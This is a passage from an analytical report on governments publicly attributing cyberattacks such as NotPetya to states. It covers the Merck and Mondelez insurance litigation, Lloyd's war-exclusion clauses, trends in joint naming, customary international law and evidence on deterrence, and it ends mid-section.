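That court was hearing a dispute over who should pay for the damage at Merck, the American drug maker. The malware infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all. Merck had up to $1.75 billion in property insurance above a $150 million deductible. Its policies covered "all risks" except those they specifically excluded, and they expressly counted corrupted data as physical damage.

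One exclusion in Merck's insurance applied to "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Insurers have used war exclusions for centuries because war can cause losses too large and unpredictable to price. To rely on this exclusion, Merck's insurers had to show both that Russia or its agents were behind NotPetya and that the attack was hostile or warlike as the policy meant those words.

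Merck reported its loss in July 2017. The insurers first expressly raised the exclusion in March 2018, the month after governments blamed Russia. The timing suggests that the official statements encouraged them, but they also hired Kroll, a security consultancy, which concluded "with high confidence" that people working for or on behalf of Russia were very likely responsible. Merck disputed this, so the parties were still arguing in an American court about Russia's responsibility, which the White House had stated as fact.

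Neither the trial judge nor the appeal judges decided who was right. On 6 December 2021 the trial judge ruled that the exclusion didn't apply, because Merck could reasonably have read it as covering only traditional forms of warfare. The judge wrote that insurers knew states were carrying out cyberattacks but had left the wording virtually unchanged for years.

By the time of the appeal, many insurers had settled, and the remaining eight were disputing about $699 million of cover. They argued that "hostile" in the policy exclusion meant showing ill will or a desire to harm. In May 2023 the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey unanimously rejected this argument in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). Courts read exclusions narrowly, and the judges held that this one required military action. The exclusion therefore did not apply to a cyberattack on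 a company that supplied accounting software to civilian customers, "regardless of whether the attack was instigated by a private actor" or a government.

The judges also looked at earlier rulings on similar exclusions. One court had upheld an exclusion after a military flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon during the Vietnam War and burned it down, because the flare was part of a military operation. Another had refused to apply one after hijackers blew up a Pan Am airliner. In the judges' view, NotPetya was not closely enough connected to a military action or objective.

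The judges' reasoning is persuasive as a reading of an insurance contract but much weaker as a description of NotPetya. They called it a "non-military cyberattack" outside any armed conflict, but did not discuss the fighting between Russia and Ukraine since 2014. If the Russian military did launch NotPetya to damage Ukraine, the connection to a conflict is not hard to see. The judges could still have ruled for Merck on the ground that the direct target was a civilian software company. They declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover.

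Four international lawyers who supported Merck in the appeal argued that "war" and "hostilities" refer to armed force between states, and that the US government had been careful not to stretch those terms to cover cyberattacks. The White House, for example, had not called NotPetya an armed attack or an act of war. The insurers could therefore cite official statements about who was responsible for NotPetya, but they had no official support for treating it as war or hostilities.

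*Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (Insurance Journal, 2024) reported that New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to hear the case. The remaining insurers settled on 3 January 2024, just before the hearing, on confidential terms. The $1.4 billion in the title of Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024) was the size of Merck's original claim, not the settlement. Because the case settled, the appeal ruling stands as a precedent in New Jersey, though courts elsewhere need not follow it.

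### Mondelez and the jury that never decided

The food company Mondelez came closer to a verdict on Russia's role. It had lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops and claimed $100 million from Zurich American under a policy that covered damage from "the malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction". Zurich at first handled this as an ordinary claim and promised a $10 million interim payment, according to The Irish Times' *Mondelez sues Zurich over 100m cyberhack insurance claim*. In June 2018 Zurich refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action almost identical to the one in Merck's policies.

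Mondelez sued in an Illinois state court that October. Garrie and Rosen (2019) thought it would be hard to argue that NotPetya was not "hostile" and saw the real question as whether a state had carried it out. They expected Zurich to rely on the official accusations by the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The New Jersey judges, by contrast, later decided their case on the meaning of "hostile" and did not rule on who was responsible.

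In Illinois, however, both questions went to trial. The exclusion was one of two issues for the jury, according to Masters (2022), a presentation to European insurance lawyers. *NotPetya Came From State Actor, Not Vandalism, Jury Hears* (Wood, 2022) reports that on 26 October 2022, near the end of a two-week trial, jurors heard that NotPetya was a "destructive operation" likely carried out by Russia and not simple vandalism. More than four years after the White House statement, lawyers were still presenting evidence of who was responsible, and the jury could have rejected it.

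The companies settled the next day, when the trial was due to close. They did not disclose the terms, according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*. Had the case reached a verdict, it would have been the first time anyone had weighed the evidence for Russia's role after hearing two opposing sides. The verdict would have bound only Mondelez and Zurich, though, and Russia was not there to defend itself.

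### When a contract gives a government's word legal effect

Insurers could avoid such trials by agreeing with their customers in advance on how to decide who was behind an attack. In November 2021, a month before Merck won in the trial court, the Lloyd's Market Association published four model exclusions that included such a method. The association represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London insurance market.

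Under these clauses, the main factor in deciding who was responsible for an attack was whether the government of the country where the affected computers were physically located had attributed it to another state or to those acting on that state's behalf. Until the government did so, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about responsibility and did not have to pay. If the government took unreasonably long or never named anyone, the insurer had to prove the attribution with other evidence.

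So a political statement could help decide whether a company received hundreds of millions of dollars, even if the government published no evidence. It had this effect only because the insurer and the company had agreed that it would, and only between them. The insurer would still have had to show that the attack was of an excluded kind, such as one carried out in the course of a war or one that seriously disrupted a state's essential services.

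NotPetya came too early for these clauses, but applying them to the statements of February 2018 shows how much would have depended on their wording:

| Where the damaged computers were | What that government had said | Would it count as attribution to a state? |
|---|---|---|
| United States or Britain | The Russian military was responsible | Yes |
| Australia | "Russian state sponsored actors" were responsible | Probably, if "sponsored" means acting on Russia's behalf |
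| New Zealand | Its partners had attributed the attack to Russia, and it supported them | Arguable |
| Canada | "Actors in Russia" had developed the malware | Probably not |
| A country that had said nothing | Nothing | No; the insurer would need other evidence |

A multinational such as Merck could therefore have received different answers about coverage for its offices in different countries, although the same malware had hit them all within minutes. The clauses would also have given governments a new reason to hesitate before naming an attacker, because doing so could cost their own companies insurance payments. Those companies might lobby their government to keep quiet or use vaguer words.

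In August 2022 Lloyd's went further and told its insurers that specialist cyber policies beginning or renewing from 31 March 2023 must exclude the most serious state-backed attacks and set out how the parties would attribute an attack to a state. After Merck won on appeal, proposed changes to war exclusions became the next concern for companies buying insurance, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023).

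By then the Lloyd's Market Association had reduced the role of governments. In January 2023 it issued two new versions of each clause. In one, the insurer and the customer consider whatever reasonable evidence is available, which may include an official attribution, and the insurer still has to prove its case. The other doesn't mention attribution, so an insurer relying on it would have to convince a court of who was responsible, as Zurich was trying to do when it settled with Mondelez.

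## How widespread has joint naming become since 2018?

Governments have continued to jointly accuse other states of cyberattacks since NotPetya, and many more now take part. Almost all belong to the EU or NATO or are close allies of the United States. The documents they sign differ a good deal, and some commit a government to very little.

| Date | Accused | Accusers | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2018 | The GRU, over a series of attacks | Seven governments, with support from 13 more, the EU and NATO | Mostly government statements, plus a US indictment |
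| 19 July 2021 | China, over the Microsoft Exchange hack | The Five Eyes and Japan; the EU and NATO in weaker terms | Government and alliance statements |
| 10 May 2022 | Russia, over the Viasat hack | The EU and the Five Eyes, among others | Government and EU statements |
| 27 August 2025 | Hackers sponsored by the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon | 23 agencies from 13 countries | Technical advisory |
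| 13 July 2026 | Russia | NATO's North Atlantic Council, after statements by Britain and the EU | Alliance statement |
| 8 October 2026 | A Chinese company and the hackers it helped | Ten agencies from seven countries | Technical advisory |

### The GRU, Microsoft Exchange and Viasat

The disclosures of October 2018 covered far more than the NotPetya accusation had. The UK government first attributed four more attacks to the GRU, including BadRabbit, ransomware that disrupted the Kyiv metro and Odessa airport, and the hack of the Democratic National Committee. Later that day, after the Netherlands described a GRU attempt to hack the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague, Britain added four more operations. It also listed 12 names used for the GRU's hackers, including Sandworm and Fancy Bear.

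Britain now said the attacks were "in flagrant violation of international law", which it had not said about NotPetya in February. It did not say which rule any of the attacks had broken, although they ranged from publishing athletes' medical files to disabling computers at an airport.

More governments also took part. Kenny (2020), in *Case Studies in the Attribution of Cyber Operations to a State*, separated the states that made an accusation themselves from those that only supported one. By this method, five governments accused Russia over NotPetya, with eight supporting them, and seven accused the GRU in October, with 13 supporting them. New Zealand went from supporter to accuser. In February it had relied on its partners' conclusions, but in October its signals intelligence agency said it had itself established "clear links" between the Russian government and the attacks.

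The accusations of July 2021 concerned hackers who had broken into tens of thousands of organisations through flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server program. The United States blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, and Britain blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state. The EU said only that the activity had come from Chinese territory, and urged China not to let hackers operate from there. This wording echoed the 2015 UN norm on the use of a state's territory and left open whether the Chinese government was behind the attack. NATO acknowledged that some of its members had blamed China, but did not make the accusation itself.

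The EU was more direct about the attack on the satellite company Viasat. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of the company's modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. On 10 May, less than eleven weeks later, the EU, Britain, the United States and others blamed the Russian Federation by name. Attribution of NotPetya had taken nearly eight months. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents' online *Attribution Tracker* also finds that attribution has become faster on average, although it includes attributions by security firms and hackers' claims of responsibility as well as attributions by governments.

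### What do the signatories commit themselves to?

A ministerial statement can commit a government more than other kinds of statement. A minister who accuses another state in the government's own name has to defend the accusation at home and to the state accused, but a minister can also just support an ally's accusation. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) found that governments coordinate in three main ways: they join a coordinated accusation, support another state's accusation with or without an assessment of their own, or endorse it afterwards. A government that supports an accusation without its own assessment takes a political side but doesn't vouch for the evidence.

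NATO's statements work in a similar way. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest decision-making body, represents all 32 members (Valente Rasquinho, 2026, *NATO'dan Rusya'nın siber faaliyetlerine kınama*). In NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2025), the members condemned Russia's cyber activities and said they "recognise" that Estonia, France, Britain and the United States had recently attributed attacks to the GRU. The members did not say as a group that they had reached the same conclusion.

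The Council took the same approach on 13 July 2026. NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026) called Russia's activities a threat to its members' security. It noted the accusations Britain and the EU had just made, and called on Russia to stop activities that "disregard agreed international norms", according to the Kyiv Independent's *EU, UK impose first-ever joint sanctions against Russian cyber-war complex* (2026). So every member, including Turkey and Hungary, accepted that Russia was attacking allies and ignoring the norms, but none had to say which norm Russia had broken or who had carried out a particular attack.

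The EU's *Cyber / Russia*, issued the same day, was much more specific. In it, the EU said that the 16th Centre of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, controlled several hacking groups and had targeted at least nine EU countries. One of the groups was Turla, which Britain and the United States had described in October 2019 only as "suspected to be Russia-based". The EU also said that some criminals, hacktivists and companies were acting under Russia's "instructions, direction or control". That wording is almost exactly the legal test for holding a state responsible for private hackers, though the EU did not say which ones met it.

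The EU went much further than it had in April 2018, when it condemned NotPetya without mentioning Russia. It also imposed sanctions on nine people and four organisations, and its sanctions envoy told the Kyiv Independent that the EU and Britain had never before aligned such measures ahead of an announcement. The EU did not accuse Russia of breaking international law, and said instead that all states should respect it. Separately, the Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) did describe the sanctions as a reaction to actions "violating international law", but it did not specify which rule. Romania's president also condemned the FSB's groups that day and said Romania was among their targets, according to *Romania condemns Russian-linked cyberattacks targeting EU and NATO allies* (Marica, 2026).

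Poland had particular reason to speak up, because hackers had tried to disrupt its energy grid in December 2025. British officials said the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity in winter. Britain attributed it to the FSB's 16th Centre, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Five months earlier, *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) had attributed the same attack to Sandworm, the GRU's Unit 74455. Unless both services took part, one of these attributions is wrong. Russia would be legally responsible either way, since both services are organs of the state, but the disagreement shows that the unit can be hard to identify even when people agree on the country.

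Intelligence and cyber security agencies write technical advisories mainly to help organisations find and remove intruders, so the advisories contain far more technical detail than a minister's statement. In the Salt Typhoon advisory of August 2025, agencies accused hackers sponsored by the Chinese government of targeting telecommunications, transport and military networks around the world. They linked this activity to several companies in China that supply cyber products and services to the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military, and named three of them (NSA, 2025).

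That is not enough to make China legally responsible. A company doesn't become part of the state by selling it services, and "sponsored" has the same weakness here as in Australia's NotPetya statement. By signing, the agencies endorsed a description of the hackers' methods and a loosely defined link with the Chinese government, but they did not commit their governments to a claim that China had broken a rule.

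The advisory of 8 October 2026 was even vaguer about China's role. In the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), the agencies accused Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company, of enabling hackers to steal data from organisations in several regions. They described the company as having "links to the Chinese government". Nearly 40 of the document's 58 pages list traces that organisations can look for in their own systems. A hospital that finds one can confirm that the hackers were in its systems, but not who they worked for.

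The number of signatures is also a poor guide to the number of investigations. The information in the October 2026 advisory came from several FBI investigations, so the ten agencies may have relied on essentially one body of evidence. The Salt Typhoon advisory had a broader basis. CISA said it drew on investigations in multiple countries, but the agencies did not disclose how many of the 13 countries had investigated or whether they had reached their conclusions separately.

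Agencies can make stronger claims in an advisory. On 9 December 2025, the United States and partners including at least nine EU members published one about supposedly independent pro-Russian hacktivists. They linked the group CARR to Unit 74455. According to Bendiek and colleagues, they also said that some of CARR's members had left to start another group because they were unhappy with their GRU funding. The agencies alleged that a Russian organisation set up on the Kremlin's behalf had created a third group, NoName057(16), and that the organisation's employees helped choose the group's targets. Choosing a group's targets is much closer to legal control than merely having links to the group.

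### How often does it happen?

Kenny's list of coordinated attributions runs from December 2017, when governments blamed North Korean hackers for WannaCry, to October 2019:

| Date | Operation or group | States that made an accusation | States that only supported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | WannaCry | 3 | 3 |
| February 2018 | NotPetya | 5 | 8 |
| March 2018 | Hacking of universities by Iran's Mabna Institute | 2 | 0 |
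| May 2018 | Hacking of internet routers by Russian hackers | 3 | 0 |
| October 2018 | GRU attacks | 7 | 13, plus the EU and NATO |
| December 2018 | Spying by the Chinese group APT10 | 5 | 10 |
| October 2019 | Turla's use of Iranian hackers' tools | 2 | 0 |

That makes one case in December 2017, five in 2018 and one in 2019. The number of countries taking part did not grow steadily either. Large groups joined the accusations over destructive attacks and major spying campaigns, while Britain and the United States made some of the other accusations by themselves.

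EuRepoC recorded five joint attributions for 2025, all for incidents outside the EU. EU members took part in two, both with the Five Eyes. One blamed GRU hackers for attacks on Britain, and the other blamed hackers with ties to the Chinese state for spyware used against Uyghur, Tibetan and Taiwanese groups. EuRepoC tracked about 660 cyber operations worldwide that year, so governments jointly attributed fewer than one in a hundred.

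The figures for 2018 and 2025 can't show a trend, because EuRepoC has a stricter definition. It counts an attribution as joint only if several countries make a single assessment together. The NotPetya accusers published separate statements with different conclusions, so those probably would not count. EuRepoC also counts attributions of specific incidents, which explains why it found no joint attribution for an attack on an EU member in 2025, even though nine EU members signed the December advisory on Russian hacktivists. Bendiek and colleagues note that Denmark did not sign that advisory and, nine days later, issued its own statement blaming two of the same groups for attacks on Danish organisations.

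Governments much more often accuse another state alone. Rupp and Paulus studied 164 official attributions by four countries:

| Accusing state | Official attributions |
|---|---|
| United States | 109 |
| Germany | 32 |
| Australia | 17 |
| Japan | 6 |

Two thirds of these came from the United States. They include criminal charges and sanctions as well as political statements, which helps to explain the American lead. The study did not cover Britain, so the table is not a worldwide ranking of the most frequent accusers.

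EuRepoC also finds that American accusers are the most active, but it counts private companies alongside governments. Within the EU, Slovakia comes first because one large security company, presumably ESET, has its headquarters there. The main targets of all these attributions are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

Most cyberattacks never lead to an official accusation. According to Rupp and Paulus, by August 2023 EuRepoC had recorded only 259 incidents that the government or another state body of the victim's country had attributed. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* contains 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024.

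### Who stays out?

Across Kenny's seven cases, 21 states accused another state or supported an accusation. Japan was the only one outside Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. No African or Latin American government took part.

The group has since grown, mostly within Europe. Italy and Spain signed the Salt Typhoon advisory. France, which issued no statement of its own over Georgia in 2020, publicly blamed the GRU for cyberattacks in a statement in April 2025. South Korea signed an Australian-led advisory on Chinese hackers in July 2024. If every EU and NATO member counts as a participant because of those organisations' statements, the cases described here involve a little over 40 of the UN's 193 members.

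The victims are spread much more widely than the signatories. The FBI and its partners said the hackers described in the October 2026 advisory had also targeted organisations across Southeast Asia and Africa, but no agency from either region signed the advisory. Governments there may not have been asked, or may have declined.

*Public Cyber Attribution in the Global South*, a paper from the British think tank RUSI, gives several reasons for their absence. It draws on two expert workshops held in December 2025 and focuses on Asia and the Pacific. Western governments often share too little information for others to judge an accusation. Many countries also have more urgent concerns than cyberattacks, and some see a double standard in how Western governments treat their own hacking and that of other states. A government that accuses the wrong state risks retaliation and embarrassment, and few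 can investigate well enough to be confident. Several workshop participants also saw naming as mainly a political gesture.

Some of these governments do make their own accusations. RUSI mentions cases from Samoa, Azerbaijan, Venezuela, Singapore and Ethiopia. Singapore made its first in 2025, against UNC3886, a hacking group linked to China. India and Pakistan have each blamed hacking groups for attacks without explicitly linking those groups to the other country. RUSI therefore treats attribution as a spectrum, from silence through indirect references to full accusations of a state.

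Many governments outside the Western alliances seem to want to choose when to speak about an attack and how directly. They would give up some of that choice by signing a text that Washington or London had drafted, so their absence from joint statements doesn't show a lack of interest in attribution.

### Is it becoming customary law?

Joint naming could reasonably be called an emerging state practice, since governments now do it repeatedly and in set ways. But it can become customary law only if states also believe that the law requires or permits it, a condition known as *opinio juris*.

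The practice has to be widespread, representative and consistent. Just over 40 participants is a substantial number, but they are hardly representative because they include no African or Latin American states and only two Asian ones. The practice is also not very consistent. Rupp and Paulus compared only the United States and three of its allies and still found limited agreement on how to attribute an attack. The four governments named individual officers in some accusations and only a hacking group in others, and they rarely stated how certain they were.

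A custom can form among a smaller group of states, but it would bind only those states. A Western custom therefore could not bind Russia or China.

Whether the accusers have the necessary legal belief depends on what the new rule would be. There is good evidence that they hold it for a modest rule, that a government may publicly accuse another state of a cyberattack without going to court. The United States has said since 2016 that each state judges the facts for itself. Australia's legal position, in the CCDCOE's collection, says that it relies on its own agencies and on consultations with partners when it decides to attribute unlawful activity to another state. But governments didn't need a new custom to permit such accusations, because no general rule of international law had forbidden them.

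Nothing in the record supports a rule giving joint accusations enough legal weight that other states must treat them as established, though such a rule would be more useful. Even NATO members only "recognise" or note each other's accusations, and the EU has insisted that each member decides for itself who was responsible. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that a political attribution cannot by itself justify countermeasures.

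Finnemore and Hollis suggested that the accusations might also help to make the condemned attacks illegal. The evidence for this has improved a little. Britain alleged a violation of international law in October 2018, and Poland did so in 2026, but neither said which rule had been broken. In the joint texts of July 2026, NATO referred to norms and the EU only told Russia to respect the law. *From Cyber Norms to Cyber Rules* (2017) criticised governments for being extremely reluctant to take positions on disputed legal questions and for using the vaguer word "norms" instead. Governments have since published many legal positions, but they still rarely apply them when making accusations.

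Brazil, by contrast, has published a legal position but doesn't appear among the accusers in any of these cases. In that position, published in 2021, it argued that the ordinary customary rules on attributing conduct to a state apply in cyberspace because no special ones exist. Its legal views count towards *opinio juris* on those rules, but its silence about particular attacks doesn't clearly show whether it accepts joint naming.

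### China and Russia make accusations too

China and Russia usually deny the accusations and complain that the accusers have shown no evidence. In 2021 China called the Microsoft Exchange accusations groundless and described the United States as the biggest source of cyberattacks. In August 2026 it also rejected the American accusations about the hacking group QTFY.

Both countries now publicly accuse the United States as well. China began doing so in 2020, according to Rupp and Paulus, and in 2022 it alleged that the US National Security Agency had hacked a Chinese military research university. In April 2025 police in the Chinese city of Harbin named three alleged NSA agents, accused them of attacks connected with that year's Asian Winter Games, and offered rewards for information about them. This closely resembles American indictments of Russian and Chinese officers, who are also unlikely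 to stand trial. RUSI reports that China has also accused Taiwan, and that its accusations have become more frequent and more assertive.

Russia did something similar in June 2023, when the FSB accused the NSA of hacking thousands of Apple phones to spy on Russian diplomats. On the same day, Kaspersky published technical evidence of malware on its own employees' iPhones but did not say which state was responsible. Outsiders could check that the malware existed but had to take the FSB's word for the rest, much as with the British and American accusations over NotPetya.

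These cases make it harder for China or Russia to argue that a state may not accuse another outside a court. They also show that Western governments are no longer the only ones to make public accusations, although joint naming is still largely a Western practice. China and Russia made these accusations alone. This could be because they have fewer allies willing to take the risk, or because they prefer to settle the rules another way. Russia, for example, has argued for more than two decades that cyberspace may need an entirely new legal regime (Visek, 2025, *International Law and Cyberspace*).

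A government in Africa or Southeast Asia now hears accusations from both sides, often with the crucial evidence withheld. The larger coalition isn't necessarily more reliable, because its members share intelligence and have reasons to support one another. RUSI asks whether Western governments are ready to engage with accusations from outside the West, including those against the United States. If they dismiss China's claims because China hasn't shown who was behind an attack, they will find it hard to ask undecided governments to accept their own claims without such evidence.

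## Does public naming change how states behave?

Public naming has not stopped Russia from attacking civilian infrastructure abroad. In April 2022, four years after governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, researchers caught the unit responsible, the GRU's Unit 74455, trying to cut off electricity in Ukraine. Nobody knows whether Russia would have done more if no one had named it, and few researchers have tried to find out. But deterrence is only one aim of naming an attacker, and some of the others are easier to achieve.

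### What accusers hope to achieve

Sasha Romanosky and Benjamin Boudreaux asked 15 senior American professionals in technology, government and policy why the United States names attackers. The most common answer was to promote deterrence, according to Jon Bateman's chapter in a collection by Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*. Accusers have five main aims:

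- to deter the accused state, and others that are watching, from similar attacks
- to warn defenders, so that they look for the attackers and fix the flaws they use
- to justify penalties such as sanctions and criminal charges
- to rally allies, who may then share intelligence or join in a response
- to mark a norm, by showing which attacks the accuser considers unacceptable

Egloff and Smeets (2021) point out in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that the success of public attribution depends on its aim, so a statement that deters nobody may still be worth making. They also note that a famous case helps an intelligence agency defend its budget, a motive governments rarely advertise. Bateman adds that victims can press governments to respond publicly. American prosecutors charged a group of Iranian hackers in March 2016 largely because big banks wanted the government to take public action.

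### What Unit 74455 did next

The unit's attack on the Winter Olympics came six days before Britain's statement about NotPetya, so it doesn't show that the unit ignored the accusation. Later operations are better evidence:

| Date | What the unit allegedly did | Who blamed it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Sent phishing emails to investigators of the nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, England | US prosecutors |
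| From August 2019 | Exploited a flaw in Exim, a widely used mail server program | The US National Security Agency |
| October 2019 | Disrupted thousands of Georgian websites | Georgia, Britain, the United States and others |
| April 2022 | Tried to cut off power in Ukraine with a new version of Industroyer | ESET and Ukraine's computer emergency team |
| October 2022 | Caused a power cut in Ukraine during Russian missile strikes | Mandiant |
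| October 2022 | Spread ransomware among transport companies in Ukraine and Poland | Microsoft |
| December 2023 | Disabled Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile network | Ukraine's security service |

By 2022 the unit had also been under EU sanctions for almost two years, and six of its officers faced American criminal charges. The accusers may have hoped that Russia would give up such attacks, but the unit still went after the same kinds of target, including the power grid.

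None of these operations spread around the world as NotPetya had. The accusations may have made Russia more careful about malware it couldn't control, but NotPetya had also hit Russian companies, which gave Russia its own reason to be careful. The unit may also have had no use for another worldwide outbreak.

### Why later attacks don't settle the question

To measure the effect of naming, researchers would need to know what Russia would have done otherwise. Suppose the GRU would have carried out ten destructive attacks in a year if nobody had named it, but carried out eight after the accusation. The accusation would have prevented two attacks, but outsiders would see only the eight and conclude that it had failed.

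The war makes the comparison harder still, because after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia had much stronger reasons to attack Ukrainian power companies and much less reputation to protect. More attacks in 2022 than in 2019 would therefore be weak evidence of what effect the 2018 statements had.

Outsiders also see only the attacks that someone discovers and discloses. Exposed hackers often change their tools, so investigators may lose track of a group and wrongly conclude that it has stopped. Bateman thinks that assessing the effect of naming accurately would require secret intelligence on how the accused reacted, and concludes that its deterrent value "remains an open question".

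This uncertainty gives the defenders of naming only limited support. The United States has never suffered a catastrophic cyberattack, and some American analysts argue that deterrence must therefore be working to some degree. But foreign governments may equally have held back because they fear a military response, or because such an attack is hard to carry out. And if defenders can explain every attack by saying that there would have been more without naming, no evidence could count against their claim.

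The best example of naming contributing to a change in a government's policy comes from China. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military hackers with stealing trade secrets. In September 2015, after the United States also threatened sanctions, the two countries agreed not to use hacking to steal business secrets for their own companies. American officials and private security firms then reported less Chinese spying on American targets, although it later returned to its earlier level. Even in this case, nobody can separate the effect of the public accusations from that of the threatened sanctions.

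### What researchers have measured

Few studies test whether naming affects attackers. The fullest is Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), by nine postgraduate students. They compared the timing of public disclosures with the known activity of eight hacking groups, and interviewed experts to check their conclusions:

| Group | Linked to | What happened after exposure |
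|---|---|---|
| APT1 | China | Paused for about five weeks after Mandiant's 2013 report and took 153 days to return to normal; disappeared after the US charges of 2014 |
| APT10 | China | Paused for eight to ten weeks after a 2017 report; disappeared after US charges in 2018 |
| APT34 | Iran | Paused for eight to ten weeks after a large leak |
| APT33 | Iran | Pauses did not match the disclosures |
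| Lazarus | North Korea | Continued with the same tools |
| APT28 | Russia's GRU | Paused for about three months after US charges in 2018 |
| APT29 | Russian intelligence | Continued, and was sometimes more active |
| Cobalt | Criminals | Unaffected, because disclosures came after its operations had ended |

Students at Columbia SIPA concluded that disclosures meant to deter had "unequivocally failed", but often slowed hacking groups down for a while. Two Chinese groups disappeared, but even this may not count as success, because the students thought their members had probably moved to other groups.

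The study can't show that exposure caused the pauses, because it had no comparison group of unexposed hackers and relied on public information about when each group was active. The students also chose famous groups that had been exposed many times, and these may have been unusually good at surviving exposure. Many of the disclosures came from security firms or leaks, so the results are limited evidence of how joint statements by governments affect hackers. The study did not include Unit 74455, but it did include APT28, which also belongs to the GRU.

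Other research counts accusations but doesn't measure their effect. *Re-ordering accountability* identifies 20 joint public attributions between 2015 and 2025 and traces how the coalitions and their targets changed. *Strategic Publicity?*, a thesis with a dataset of American attributions from 2010 to 2020, examines when the United States names a state. Neither can show what the accused states would have done if they had not been named.

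Survey experiments can measure effects more cleanly, because researchers give randomly chosen people different versions of a story, but they measure the public's reaction rather than the attackers'. For *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), Jardine, Porter and Shandler varied how certain the attribution was in an experiment with 2,025 Americans. People were less willing to support economic, diplomatic or military retaliation when the attribution was less certain. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) reports that they wanted about 60 percent certainty before supporting a response, though this depended on which country was suspected. Britain's "almost certainly" is far above that threshold.

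The public's response to an accusation also depends on who endorses it. In two American survey experiments for *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave found that both Democrats and Republicans responded much more favourably to an endorsement by independent experts than to one by the intelligence agencies. An earlier American experiment by Kreps and Das (2017), in *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity*, found more support for retaliation when both parties agreed on who was responsible. These results suggest that governments could win more support at home by letting outsiders check their evidence, but they don't show that doing so would influence Russia or China.

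### Warning defenders

The strongest evidence for the benefits of attribution concerns defence. *The Attribution Dividend* (2024), from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), argues that European governments should concentrate on making attacks harder and more expensive. When investigators share what they have learned about a group's methods, other organisations can close the same gaps and search their own networks for intruders, which forces the group to find a new way in.

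Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had broken into American infrastructure, apparently to prepare for sabotage. In January 2024 American authorities dismantled a network of hijacked home and office routers that the group had used to hide its activity. By August the group was using a previously unknown software flaw to get into internet providers. Such flaws are rare and valuable, so SWP takes this as a sign that the group now needed more resources to gain access. But Volt Typhoon kept operating, and SWP concedes that blaming China publicly had produced "no perceptible change in behaviour".

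Unit 74455 had a similar setback in May 2018, when researchers exposed VPNFilter, malware that had infected hundreds of thousands of routers, and the FBI seized part of the system that controlled it. British and American agencies later reported that the unit had replaced VPNFilter with new malware, Cyclops Blink, which it was using by June 2019, about a year after the exposure.

Most of this benefit comes from technical details, which a government can publish without accusing anyone. After hackers broke into the Swiss defence company RUAG, the Swiss government described the methods of the group Turla without blaming a state. Naming the state can still get people's attention. Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the NSA, said the agency had publicly blamed the GRU for exploiting a particular flaw because overworked network administrators move quickly when they hear that a foreign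 intelligence service is using one.

A warning can also spoil an attack that depends on publicity. In 2016 American news organisations reported on emails Russia had stolen from the Clinton campaign, long before the US government said who was behind the leak. When several of them received hacked internal documents from the Trump campaign in August 2024, they decided not to publish details because they suspected a foreign power, so few readers saw the contents. Microsoft and American intelligence agencies supported that suspicion with public warnings.

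NotPetya's accusers could offer defenders much less, because security firms had described the malware in detail months earlier.

### Penalties, allies and norms

Naming is often a legal step towards a penalty, because American law requires the government to publicly name the people and organisations it sanctions or prosecutes. But the penalties may be weak. Many of the hackers have no significant ties to American banks, and Lawfare describes arrests as "the exception".

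Governments have had more visible success in rallying allies. New Zealand supported the NotPetya statements and within eight months was making accusations itself. When the United States blamed China for the Microsoft Exchange hack in 2021, NATO condemned Chinese cyber activity for the first time. A senior American official said the joint accusation had helped build support for sharing more intelligence. The official had an interest in presenting the accusation as a success, and the allies might have moved closer anyway because the same hackers were attacking them.

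The evidence that public naming shapes norms is weaker. The US intelligence official Jim Richberg, quoted in C4ISRNET's *Why the government will publicly name the hackers who attack the US* (2018), compared attribution to putting up "No Trespassing" signs on unfenced land, because people may come to think they have a right to cross if the owner never objects. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* similarly argues that repeated accusations can gradually shape what states consider acceptable. It supports this with data on accusations from 2000 to 2023 and a case study of Iran's 2022 attack on Albania, but a growing number of accusations doesn't show that attackers accept the norm.

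To change how states behave, public naming also has to make clear what is forbidden. In 2015 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect in the theft of millions of American government personnel records. But he also indicated that China had broken no rule, saying "you have to kind of salute the Chinese" because the United States would have done the same if it could. The NotPetya statements did condemn the attack, so they could at least serve as the opening bid that Finnemore and Hollis describe.

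### The "punishment problem"

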